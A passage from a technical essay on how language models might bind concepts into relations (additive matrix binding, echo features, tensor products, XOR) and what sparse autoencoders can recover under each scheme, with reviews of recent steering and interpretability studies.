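With the matrix, the first number is 1 when a duck is on top and the third is 1 when a duck is underneath. The second and fourth numbers do the same for a capybara.

If an SAE trains on many scenes like this, in which the duck and the capybara also sit on and under other things, it should learn four latents for the two animals, one along each axis. Someone who knows what each latent means can then tell from the active latents which animal is on top. But the dictionary contains only the four directions, and $e_1$ is perpendicular to both $e_2$ and $e_3$, so nothing in it indicates that $e_1$ and $e_3$ both mean duck. Someone labelling the latents from their most strongly activating texts might call both of them "duck" and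 dismiss one as a duplicate.

Whether an SAE learns these four latents depends on its training data. If it were trained on only the two scenes in the table, two latents would be enough, one per scene. If it were trained on all four arrangements of two animals, including a duck on a duck, its data would be structured much like that of Anders and colleagues, whose SAEs mostly learned combinations of colour and shape. With 100 animals, a few hundred latents could cover the 200 combinations of animal and position but not the 10,000 pairs.

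### Reading the items back

In a larger space, feature directions overlap slightly and the readings are no longer exact. To ask whether feature $i$ is present in the first item, take the inner product of $r$ with $Av_i$:

$$\langle r, Av_i\rangle = \langle Ax, Av_i\rangle + \langle By, Av_i\rangle = \langle x, v_i\rangle + \langle By, Av_i\rangle$$

The last step assumes that $A$ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. The first term is then the ordinary reading of feature $i$ in $x$, and the second is interference from $y$. If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, $By$ is nearly perpendicular to $Av_i$, so the interference is small. Reading $y$ works the same way, with $Bv_i$ in place of $Av_i$.

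The interference grows with the number of items. Suppose each item has ten active features of strength 1 with random directions, in a space of 512 dimensions like Pythia-70M's residual stream. When one item is stored alone, its other nine features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13 to the reading of the tenth. This rises to about 0.19 with two items and about 0.31 with five. Wattenberg and Viégas note that this could limit how many features a model can use if it stores long lists this way.

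The matrices do not have to be orthogonal, and most random matrices would also work. A low-rank matrix is more restrictive because it shrinks most directions to nearly zero. Only features that keep most of their length after multiplication can be recovered.

### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas generalise the duck example to $m$ features with random directions. In their idealised model, each feature is present in an item with probability $1/m$, independently of the others, so an item has one feature on average. The pair is

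$$z = x + Ay = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, (Av_i)$$

where every $a_i$ and $b_i$ is 0 or 1. For a random $A$, the directions $Av_i$ are nearly perpendicular to the $v_i$ and to one another. The pair is therefore a sparse sum of $2m$ directions, which is the kind of data that SAEs can take apart, and a capable SAE would probably learn all $2m$. Wattenberg and Viégas call $v_i$ and $Av_i$ echo features, since they stand for the same concept in different positions, and they call the duplication feature multiplicity. A list of $k$ items, each with its own matrix, would give $km$ directions.

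When the two items are drawn independently from 1,000 features, any particular pair occurs in one activation in a million, so a latent for that pair would barely improve an SAE's training loss. Items in real text are not independent, and training encourages an SAE to use a single latent for a pair that occurs often. If a language model used additive binding, an SAE trained on it would probably learn role-specific latents as well as latents for whole pairs.

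Repeated multiplication can represent trees. Fix two random matrices, $M_1$ for left branches and $M_2$ for right branches, and represent a parent with children $c_1$ and $c_2$ as $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$. For "dog bites man", the phrase "bites man" is $M_1 v_{\text{bites}} + M_2 v_{\text{man}}$, and the sentence is

$$M_1 v_{\text{dog}} + M_2M_1 v_{\text{bites}} + M_2M_2 v_{\text{man}}$$

Matrix products depend on their order, so every path through the tree has its own product. A word three levels down can be in any of eight positions, each of which gives it a different direction. Wattenberg and Viégas did not find this exact mechanism in the literature. They describe it as a linear version of the Tree-RNN, a network that builds a sentence's vector by working up its parse tree, and suggest looking for the mechanism in real networks.

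Echo features are part of the network's own representation, unlike the narrower latents that feature splitting produces, so an SAE that learns them has described the network correctly.

Echo features are also hard to spot with the usual tools. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents from separate SAEs by the angle between their directions, whether they fire on the same inputs, and how similarly the model's output changes when each is removed. It proves that two latents with perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output, so the angle alone cannot rule out a match. But for "duck on top" and "duck underneath", all three similarities would be near zero, because the directions are perpendicular, the latents rarely fire together, and the comparison of effects counts only inputs on which both are active.

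### Attention layers as slots

Adding more items to the formula gives

$$r = x + A_1y_1 + A_2y_2 + \dots + A_ky_k$$

Each matrix defines a slot that can hold information without confusing it with the contents of other slots. Attention layers work in a very similar way. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from that token and earlier ones, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. If one head attends to the previous word and another to the subject of the sentence, their matrices act as slots for "previous word" and "subject". The slots can overlap in superposition, as features do, so they don't need separate dimensions.

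If binding is additive, the vector for "shovel" in "yellow shovel" is $v_{\text{shovel}} + Av_{\text{yellow}}$. All the latents for "shovel" should keep firing, and the new ones should come from "yellow". Additive binding alone therefore doesn't explain why 20–60% of a noun's latents disappeared in the adjective experiments of Bolik and colleagues.

Wattenberg and Viégas list three differences between attention and this scheme. Layer normalisation, one of the nonlinear steps, rescales vectors as they pass through the network, so the strength of a feature's echo may depend on what else is in the vector.

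The low rank of a single head's output matrix limits how many features the head can echo. In Llama-2-7b, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a head can write only to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. A random direction projected onto a 128-dimensional subspace keeps on average 1/32 of its squared length. One head can thus echo a selected group of features but not the whole dictionary. Several heads together can echo more. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the matrices of 80 heads that copy word meanings in the same model, and the sum had full rank.

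The matrices of different heads also need not be far from the identity or nearly orthogonal to one another. If a head's matrix is close to the identity, $Av_i$ is close to $v_i$, and the scheme reduces to a plain sum. If two heads write in the same directions, their slots get mixed up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) examined this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The heads that copy information from the previous token seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream and to write to different parts of it. The matrix for "previous token" would then be a sum of several low-rank pieces. Heads that attend back to punctuation and line breaks, however, wrote to somewhat more similar subspaces than random matrices would. Real heads therefore only partly fit the picture of separate slots.

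### Detecting a concept and steering it

Researchers often look for a direction that detects a concept, then add that vector to the model's activations or subtract it to steer the model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas cite four earlier reports in which the best vector for detection was not the best for steering. They call this a predict/control discrepancy and suggest that echo features could make it more common.

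Their example is a hypothetical layer that does nothing but add information about the previous token:

$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector for token $i$ before the layer, and $A$ is an orthogonal matrix far from the identity. Suppose the model represents toxic content with a feature $v_{\text{tox}}$. After the layer, a token's vector contains $v_{\text{tox}}$ if the current word is toxic, $Av_{\text{tox}}$ if the previous word is, and both vectors if both words are.

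A linear probe trained on many tokens might learn the direction $v_{\text{tox}} + Av_{\text{tox}}$. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt learns $Av_{\text{tox}}$ alone if that token is always a harmless function word, such as "the", because the token's own toxicity is then always zero. Both probes can be accurate on their own data.

Someone who trusts the last-token probe would try to make the model less toxic by subtracting $Av_{\text{tox}}$ from every token. This removes what the model carried over from the previous word and leaves the current word's toxicity in place. If the next word depends more on the current one, the edit will do little. The most effective edit probably looks more like

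$$\tilde t = t - c_1 v_{\text{tox}} - c_2 Av_{\text{tox}}$$

with two different weights.

Suppose, for example, that the model's tendency to write a toxic word next is three times its reading along $v_{\text{tox}}$ plus its reading along $Av_{\text{tox}}$, and that these directions are perpendicular. Subtracting a unit vector along $Av_{\text{tox}}$ lowers the tendency by 1. Subtracting one along the many-token probe's direction lowers it by about 2.8, and subtracting one along the best direction, which weights the two 3 to 1, lowers it by about 3.2. The last-token probe gives the weakest of these three edits, even though it may detect toxicity perfectly on its own data.

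An SAE that found both directions would still not solve the problem. Its dictionary would have two latents that look like toxicity, and finding the right weights would require steering experiments because the latents' activations would not be enough to determine them.

### Detection and steering in later work

Several later studies found that a vector or latent that detects a concept in a language model does not necessarily steer the model well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors for 50 behaviours and found that those with a larger gap between positive and negative examples did not steer better. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts SAE latents by whether they mainly analyse the input or affect the output, and attributes earlier weak results with SAE steering to a poor choice of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts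 and Functions* (2026) likewise argues that the texts that activate a latent are not enough to show what it causes.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but steer the model away from it when added. The researchers built a vector for each attention head from the difference between its average output on texts that show a concept and on texts that don't. They tested three language models and five concepts, including truthfulness and wealth-seeking, and found heads with such vectors in every combination of model and concept. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.97 on a detection scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but adding more of it made the model's multiple-choice answers favour wealth less.

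Torop and colleagues searched for these vectors and kept the strongest three for each combination, so the result does not show how common they are. Another experiment suggests the vectors matter in practice. Inference-Time Intervention, a standard method, steers many of the heads that best detect a concept, all at once and with the same sign. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for heads whose vectors moved later heads away from the concept, which improved 27 of 30 results by 0.9% to 138%.

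Echo features could produce reversed steering if the weight $c_2$ were negative. For example, a model might use its record of the previous word to avoid repeating itself, and adding $Av_{\text{tox}}$ would then make the next word less toxic. But the experiments did not test for echoes, and other explanations fit at least as well.

Spurious correlation is the simplest explanation, and Wattenberg and Viégas raise it. If toxic comments in the training data contain more exclamation marks, a probe for toxicity will partly detect exclamation marks, and steering with it will partly change punctuation. Torop and colleagues note that earlier work explained steering failures on individual inputs by spurious correlations or by vectors that detect poorly. Poor detection cannot explain the failures of their own vectors, which they chose for detecting well, but spurious correlation still could, because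 a vector can separate the examples very well by tracking something that accompanies the concept.

A good detector's direction can also differ from the concept's own direction because the detector has to cancel noise. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies this point to SAEs, treating the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is toxicity plus formality and the second is formality alone. The best detector for toxicity subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But toxicity itself changes only the first number, so its direction is $(1, 0)$. Adding the detector's direction would make the text more toxic and less formal. The two directions differ even with a single toxicity feature and no echoes.

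The concept may also lie in a direction that does not yet affect the output. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with the difference between average activations fails when that difference does not align with the directions that the model's last step converts into words. Across 24 families of concepts, better alignment predicted stronger steering. On Gemma and OLMo, two open language models, this steering worked only at late layers.

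None of this evidence is specific to echo features. If they exist, many concepts should have a second direction, and the same matrix should link the two directions for all of them.

### One linear map for many latents

Wattenberg and Viégas propose testing this on a dictionary by finding latents that look redundant and checking whether a single linear map sends one member of each pair to the other. In the duck example, the map that sends $e_1$ to $e_3$ also sends $e_2$ to $e_4$. They write that if one map paired up enough latents, it would be strong evidence for feature multiplicity and would help organise the dictionary.

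As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test on a real model's dictionary. Two studies come close, one by pairing latents and the other by finding a suitable matrix.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied CLIP and three similar models, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in one shared space. They trained one SAE on the picture vectors and another on the caption vectors, then compared pairs of latents, one from each SAE, that fired together on a picture and its caption. The two latents in a pair tended to point in different directions, even when they fired together very consistently. For example, the picture latent and the caption latent for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

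Lee and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the $2m$ result. If a single SAE trains on both picture and caption vectors, with very sparse features and at least two latents per concept, it nearly minimises its reconstruction error by giving each concept one latent for pictures and one for captions. With fewer latents, nearby directions have to share a latent, even when they represent different concepts.

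When the researchers searched for captions by comparing the latents of the separate SAEs, a correct caption almost never ranked first. After they matched the latents one to one, a correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of pictures, compared with 6.1% for a single shared SAE. Some of the difference in direction between picture and caption latents may come from training, since SAEs trained on identical activations also disagree when they start from different random values. The matching is a list of pairs, so it would work even if no common rule connected the picture directions to the caption directions. The two forms of a concept also differ in whether they come from a picture or a caption, not in their place in a relation.

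Feucht and colleagues, by contrast, tested a matrix without an SAE dictionary. They multiplied Llama-2-7b's word vectors by the sum of the 80 copying heads' matrices, then tested analogies such as whether Athens − Greece + China landed closest to Beijing. Accuracy rose from 47% with the unchanged vectors to 80%. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce it. The model's own attention weights can therefore supply a linear map that keeps word meanings in a regular arrangement, as the matrix behind a large set of echo features would have to. They did not check whether the transformed vectors match any SAE's latents.

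The proposed test could succeed trivially. In a 512-dimensional space, a matrix can be found that maps any 512 linearly independent directions to any 512 targets, so a few hundred random pairs would fit perfectly. A fair test would fit the matrix on some pairs, use it to predict the partners of others, and compare the results with those for shuffled pairs. Taking the matrix from the attention weights, as Feucht and colleagues did, would avoid fitting. One could then multiply each latent's direction by that matrix and look for a close match in a later layer's dictionary.

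A positive result would not show what the two latents in a pair have in common. A map might connect English words to their French translations, or pictures to captions, without representing who did what to whom. Showing that the map encodes roles would require swapping two items in a sentence and checking that each concept's activity moves from one latent of its pair to the other.

A negative result would not rule out additive binding either. Since each head has its own low-rank matrix, a model could have many small groups of echoes and no single map that fits them all. The test would also miss order stored in some other way. *Order by Scale* reports a small attention-only transformer that encodes order in the relative strengths of vectors, so the duck's vector might be longer than the capybara's in one scene and shorter in the other. An SAE could then represent both scenes with the same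 two latents and no echoes. Even when a small transformer learns an additive code, as in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, SAEs may not recover it as clean latents that a map could pair up.

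## Pairs encoded as products, and features for every combination

A network could also bind two concepts by multiplying their vectors. With additive matrix binding, an SAE needs one direction for each concept in each position, and it can represent a new pair with two latents it has already learned. With multiplication, every pair of concepts has its own direction. A thousand concepts can then produce up to a million directions, and most may be too rare for an SAE to learn.

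### The outer product

Smolensky's outer product, $r = xy^T$, stores a pair as a table of products. Let $(1, 2)$ stand for a duck and $(3, 1)$ for a capybara, and write the animal on top first. The duck on the capybara and the capybara on the duck are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Someone who knows one animal can recover the other by multiplication, because

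$$ry = xy^Ty = \lVert y \rVert^2 x$$

Multiplying the left-hand table by the capybara vector gives (10, 20), which is ten times the duck vector. Flipping that table over its diagonal and multiplying it by the duck vector gives (15, 5), which is five times the capybara vector.

To store more than two items, Smolensky pairs each one with a vector for its position. The item is the filler and the position is the role. With role vectors $p$, "dog bites man" becomes

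$$v_{\text{dog}}\,p_{\text{subj}}^T + v_{\text{bites}}\,p_{\text{verb}}^T + v_{\text{man}}\,p_{\text{obj}}^T$$

This sum is a tensor product representation. If the role vectors have length one and are perpendicular, multiplying the sum by $p_{\text{subj}}$ returns the vector for "dog" and cancels the other terms. If the role vectors are only linearly independent, the same result comes from multiplying by a vector from a second set, which has one vector per role.

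### Fitting the product into one activation

Wattenberg and Viégas call the outer product "a cheat" because it is too large for the vector that has to hold it. In Pythia-70M, the table for one pair would have 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, while the residual stream has 512. The field of vector symbolic architectures, which studies ways to store structures in fixed-size vectors, has developed many methods for compressing the table into $n$ numbers from which the parts can still be approximately recovered.

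The best known of these, by Tony Plate, is circular convolution. It adds up the entries along each diagonal of the table, wrapping around at the edges:

$$(x \circledast y)_k = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} x_i\, y_{(k-i) \bmod n}$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ does not change these sums, so circular convolution alone loses the order of the pair. Binding each item to its own role vector preserves the order.

With random vectors of length one, the matching inverse operation now returns $x$ plus noise about as long as $x$ itself, so the result has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with $x$. This is still enough to identify $x$ from a list of known items. In 512 dimensions, the result's inner product with $x$ is about 1, while its inner products with unrelated vectors are typically around 0.06.

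### From m features to m² directions

Now suppose that $x$ and $y$ are both sparse sums of the same $m$ feature vectors, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, and let $\pi$ be any linear map that squeezes the table into $n$ numbers. The product respects addition, which gives

$$\pi(xy^T) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^T)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of fixed directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. But it has one direction for every ordered pair of features, up to $m^2$ in total.

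These directions don't reveal which features they share. The inner product of two tables is the product of the inner products of their parts:

$$\langle v_i v_j^T,\, v_k v_l^T \rangle = \langle v_i, v_k \rangle \langle v_j, v_l \rangle$$

For "duck on capybara" and "duck on pig", the first factor is 1 and the second is close to 0, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular even though both pairs have a duck on top.

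Suppose 1,000 features can each appear in two positions, independently and in one input in a thousand for each position. Each of the million possible ordered pairs then occurs about once in a million inputs. A set of 100 million training activations would include each feature about 100,000 times in each position, but each pair only about 100 times. With additive binding, an SAE would have only 2,000 directions to learn, one for each feature in each position, and each would be as common as its feature. A dictionary of 131,000 latents has room for all 2,000 directions but for only about 13% of the pairs.

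Product binding also causes more interference because it activates more directions. If each item in a pair has ten active features, additive binding activates 20 directions and product binding activates 100. With features of strength 1 and a random projection into 512 dimensions, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of almost 0.5 for product binding, compared with about 0.19 for additive binding.

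### Latents that are too specific, and pairs without a latent

In real text, some pairs are far more common than chance would predict. If a model used product binding, an SAE would probably learn latents for the most frequent pairs and miss most of the others. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that the dictionary from *Towards Monosemanticity* may contain such pair latents. It has no single latent for English prepositions, but it has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in text about poetry. They give "inspiring architecture" as an example of a pair an SAE might miss, because both words might be common enough for it to find while the combination is too rare. They call such undiscovered features dark matter.

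The preposition latents are weak evidence for products, because the SAE's training objective also rewards narrow latents when a model adds "preposition" and "science". But the two explanations predict different geometry. Suppose a dictionary has latents for prepositions in science, prepositions in poetry, nouns in science and nouns in poetry. If the model adds the parts, going from science to poetry changes the preposition and noun latents' directions in the same way. If the model multiplies them, the two changes are nearly perpendicular.

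With product binding, an SAE could sometimes learn part of a pair's representation and miss the rest. For example, if the vector for a capybara includes an "animal" feature, the table for the duck on the capybara includes a "duck on animal" part, which occurs much more often than the specific pair. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest that a method for automatically factoring specific latents into their two parts would help organise a dictionary.

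In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" differently, to mean all the variation in a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that a linear map from the activation could predict about half of this error, and that larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. When the number of active latents was fixed, the part that a linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size in some middle layers as dictionaries grew.

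The two meanings overlap, because a pair without a latent would normally add to the reconstruction error. But noise and slightly wrong feature strengths from the encoder can also add to the error, so its size is weak evidence about missing pairs. Information about a pair can be missing even when the error is small, if the part that identifies the pair accounts for little of the variation.

### Binary vectors and XOR

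Another family of vector symbolic methods uses vectors of zeros and ones. To bind $x$ and $y$, it fixes a permutation $P$, which rearranges the entries of a vector, and computes

$$r = x \oplus P(y)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 where two entries differ and 0 where they match. For example, let $P$ move every entry one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. If $x$ is 1100 and $y$ is 1010, then $P(y)$ is 0101 and $r = x \oplus P(y)$ is 1001. Applying XOR to $r$ and $P(y)$ returns 1100, which is $x$. Without the permutation, $r$ would not record the order of the pair. The method needs very long vectors to work reliably.

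Language models don't use binary vectors, but Wattenberg and Viégas point to two LessWrong posts from 2024 that suggest a connection. One, by Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and a co-author, is about how networks could compute XORs of sparse features in superposition. In the other, Samuel Marks reports that language models seem to represent XORs of arbitrary features.

This matters for counting features because, for two features that are either on or off,

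$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

A linear probe can read $a$ and $b$ from their own directions, but it can't read their product from those directions. If a probe can also read the XOR, the activation must contain something that depends on $ab$. Encoding such a term for every pair of 1,000 features would add 499,500 possible directions. Being able to read the XOR doesn't show that the model uses the pair, since almost any nonlinear layer that mixes two features leaves some trace of their product.

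### A few fixed roles or two open-ended lists

The count of $m^2$ assumes that both members of a pair can be any of the $m$ features. Binding to a fixed role is much cheaper. If $p_{\text{subj}}$ never changes, then the map from a filler $f$ to $\pi(f\,p_{\text{subj}}^T)$ is linear in $f$, and we can write it as a matrix:

$$\pi(f\,p_{\text{subj}}^T) = A_{\text{subj}}\,f$$

A sentence with a subject and an object is then represented as $A_{\text{subj}}x + A_{\text{obj}}y$, which is additive matrix binding. The number of directions is the number of fillers times the number of roles, so 1,000 nouns in two roles make 2,000 directions. Each noun has two echo features, and both are common enough to learn. The count becomes very large only when both members of a pair come from long lists, as with adjectives and nouns.

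Which case applies therefore depends on what a network uses as roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) compared several possibilities in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. In seven language models, they recorded the vector for the full stop after lists of three to five nouns, since this token comes after the whole list. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the list from that vector, then replaced the vector with a fitted sum of filler-role products and checked whether that network still gave the right list.

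When the role was a word's position in the list, the fitted vector worked almost as well as the real one. This scheme takes 12 roles, one for each combination of a position counted from the front and one counted from the back. When the role was instead the preceding word, the fit was substantially worse, even with 301 roles. For a vocabulary of 300 nouns, the position scheme needs 3,600 filler-role pairs and the preceding-word scheme needs about 90,000. At least in these lists, the models appear to use the scheme that needs fewer pairs.

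McCoy and colleagues needed more roles when they fitted every input token of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. The best roles combined the position of an earlier word with the position of the current one, as in "subject noun, as stored at the object's adjective". When the model ran on vectors fitted with these roles, its accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal. The list of roles was finite because the inputs followed fixed templates, but free text with nested clauses would need more.

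They also edited the fitted structure and checked the model's answers. For example, they moved "polite" in "the economists stopped the polite tourists" from the object to the subject by subtracting one filler-role product and adding another. Across 31 kinds of edit like this, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. When they edited only the vectors of the words that changed, swapping fillers worked almost as well, but changing roles worked much less well. Information about who did what is thus spread over several tokens, which is a problem for an SAE that reads one token at a time.

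A tensor product formula flexible enough to memorise every filler-role pair could fit even if the model had an unrelated direction for each one. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairs out of the fit, such as the letter C in third place. The fit can predict that pair from other examples of C and of third place only if the model combines them by a consistent rule. The predictions beat a strong guessing strategy in almost every setting, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

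However, such a fit cannot identify the model's exact method. McCoy and colleagues point out that every major vector symbolic architecture is a special case of their formula. Additive matrix binding with fixed roles is also a special case, so these results do not show that language models multiply one open-ended concept by another.

### Building a sparse autoencoder from the formula

The same formula predicts what an SAE should learn. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write an activation $h$ as

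$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, p_i^T\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the vector of a filler, $p_i$ is the vector of its role, "vec" turns the table into one long list, and $W$ and $b$ squeeze and shift the list to the size of the activation. They specify the fillers and roles of each input and train the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to match the network's activations.

They first fitted the formula to small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. The networks had been trained to copy or reverse six-token sequences. On average, the formula explained 94% of the variation in the networks' final states. When the fitted vectors replaced the real ones, the networks were 99.97% accurate.

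They then used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects, and five verbs. For three embedding models, the formula explained between 90% and 94% of the variation in the sentence vectors. For three language models, it explained between 64% and 74% of the variation in the vectors at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fits are weaker because language models aren't trained to represent sentences in those vectors.

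They build an SAE from the fit by deriving one latent for each filler-role pair. For "chef as subject", the encoder approximately undoes $W$ to recover the table, multiplies it by a vector that picks out the subject role, and compares the result with the vector for "chef". These steps are all linear, so they combine into one encoder direction and offset. The SAE needs only 159 latents: 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.

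Zhang and McCoy compared these SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same sentence vectors. They scored how well each SAE reconstructed the vectors, where 1 is perfect. They measured latent quality as the probability that a latent activates more strongly on a sentence that contains its concept than on one that doesn't, where 50% is chance. TopK latents aren't trained to represent particular concepts, so Zhang and McCoy assigned each one the filler-role pair it tracked best.

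| Model | Variation explained by the formula | TopK: reconstruction | TopK: quality | Built from the formula: reconstruction | Built from the formula: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 72.5% | 0.93 | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 92.6% | 0.97 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 80.8% | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 94.1% | 0.99 | 94.9% |
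| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 94.0% | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 97.9% | 0.98 | 99.9% |

In the language models, the formula explained at most 74% of the variation, yet the SAEs built from it reconstructed at least 98%, so the reconstruction scores don't measure how well the formula fits. The SAEs can reconstruct more because a latent can have any strength, while the formula treats each filler-role pair as either present or absent. Ignoring the ReLU, encoding with a matrix and decoding with its pseudoinverse also reproduces any variation in the space spanned by the encoder's directions, whether or not the formula predicts it.

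The quality score barely tests binding. A latent that fires on "linguist" in either position would score about 99.4% on "linguist as subject" without representing any role. It fires on every sentence with a linguist as the subject, and its only mistakes are sentences where the linguist is only the object, about one in 77 of the rest. Four of the six SAEs built from the formula scored higher than this, and none of the TopK SAEs did. The score also requires only that latents be weaker, not silent, when their concept is absent.

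Other results in the study give better evidence that the vectors record roles. Zhang and McCoy used the fitted formula to build separate linear probes for the subject and the object. On Qwen3-8B, these identified the right noun in 99.7% and 98.3% of sentences, whereas a probe that ignored roles would often confuse the two. They also fitted the formula to the embedding models after leaving out every sentence that had one of seven nouns as its subject and one of seven others as its object. The formula still explained 95% of the variation on the omitted sentences, compared with 97% on noun pairs included in the fitting. A formula without roles might also do well on this test, since much of a noun's contribution could be the same in both positions, but Zhang and McCoy don't report that comparison.

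The study therefore covers the easy case, with two roles for nouns, one for verbs, the same form for every sentence, and a list of concepts that the researchers supplied in advance. An SAE for ordinary text has to learn the fillers and roles without such a list. The experiment also doesn't require a direction for a combination of two open-ended concepts.

One result on the small recurrent networks does resemble dark matter. In a network trained to reverse sequences, a linear probe identified the first token in only 59% of cases, although the network used that token without error. When the fitted vectors replaced the real ones, the network still reversed 99.96% of sequences correctly. The first token was therefore encoded in a form that the network and the formula could use but the probe could only partly read.

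### Recurrent networks and sentence encoders

Earlier evidence that networks learn such structure was mixed. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted similar formulas to recurrent networks that memorised and repeated sequences of digits. The fit was almost perfect for a network that read from left to right, which got over 99% of sequences correct when the fitted vectors replaced its own. For a network that built its vector by working up a tree, the fit was good only when the roles were positions in the tree. None of the roles they tried fitted a third network, which read in both directions, but that network was also worse at the task.

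They then studied four models trained to encode natural sentences as vectors. A bag of words, in which every word has the same role, fitted these vectors nearly as well as any structured formula. Structure helped noticeably only when the researchers used the vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one of the tree-based models, fitted vectors that used tree positions as roles led to the same judgment as the real vectors in 76% of cases, compared with 58% for a bag of words.

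Differences in the networks' tasks probably explain much of this. A network has to record the order of a sequence to repeat it, but it can often judge the sentiment of a film review without recording word order. In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to sort letters alphabetically. The input order doesn't matter for this task, and a bag of letters fitted well. A poor fit to structured formulas may therefore show only that the network didn't need the structure.

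### Colours and shapes in CLIP

CLIP is a harder test, because matching "a red cube and a blue sphere" to the right picture requires binding items from two open-ended lists. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2022 study by Martha Lewis and colleagues that looked for vector symbolic binding in CLIP, with largely negative results. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, a 2025 study, found that although CLIP often fails to match a picture to the caption with the right pairing, a probe can recover the pairing from picture vectors or caption vectors alone.

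Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explain how both can be true. They found that the vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of two object vectors, such as one for "red cube" and one for "blue sphere". Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave a vector that behaved like the one for the edited scene. When they removed the parts of the caption vectors that stood for separate colours and shapes, a probe could still identify the objects with 99% accuracy but could hardly identify single colours or shapes.

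They found no simple rule for getting from "red" and "cube" to "red cube". They trained small networks to predict scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes, then tested them on objects absent from training. A probe could usually identify the colours and shapes present from the predicted vectors. But for the picture vectors, it identified the objects themselves at most 20% of the time, and a formula that multiplies the concept vectors scored close to zero. CLIP seems to have learned each object separately, and its picture and caption encoders probably learned different vectors for objects that were rare in training.

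This would be difficult for an SAE, which would need a separate latent for each combination of colour and shape, with no common rule to connect them. It could also leave out the combinations with little increase in reconstruction error. In CLIP's caption vectors, colours and shapes alone explained 83% of the variation between scenes, and whole objects explained 90%. A dictionary with clean latents for every colour and shape could therefore reconstruct most of each vector and still lose the information about which colour belongs to which shape.

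Uselis and colleagues also trained about 500 small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, with far better coverage of the possible objects. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects went from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. The networks that generalised best were also the ones that a product formula fitted best. This formula adds the vectors for all the colours and shapes, plus their entry-by-entry product, which is the diagonal of an outer-product table.

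A researcher who knows a rule like this can easily predict a network's vectors, but the rule doesn't make them easier for an SAE to decompose. The formula that worked best multiplies the concepts of both objects, so its product term gives every scene its own vector. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, there are 400 possible objects and 160,000 ordered two-object scenes. The additive term would still give an SAE 40 common directions for colours and shapes, but the product term, which contains the binding, would add up to 160,000 rare ones.

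## What autoencoders recover from small transformers trained on relations

With a small transformer trained on one relational task, researchers can work out how the network stores relations and then compare its method with the SAE's latents. In a full-size language model, they have to guess the method before they can check whether an SAE has found the relations. Two small attention-only transformers trained this way use quite different methods. One adds separate parts together, and the other stores order in how strongly each part is present.

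### An address in two parts

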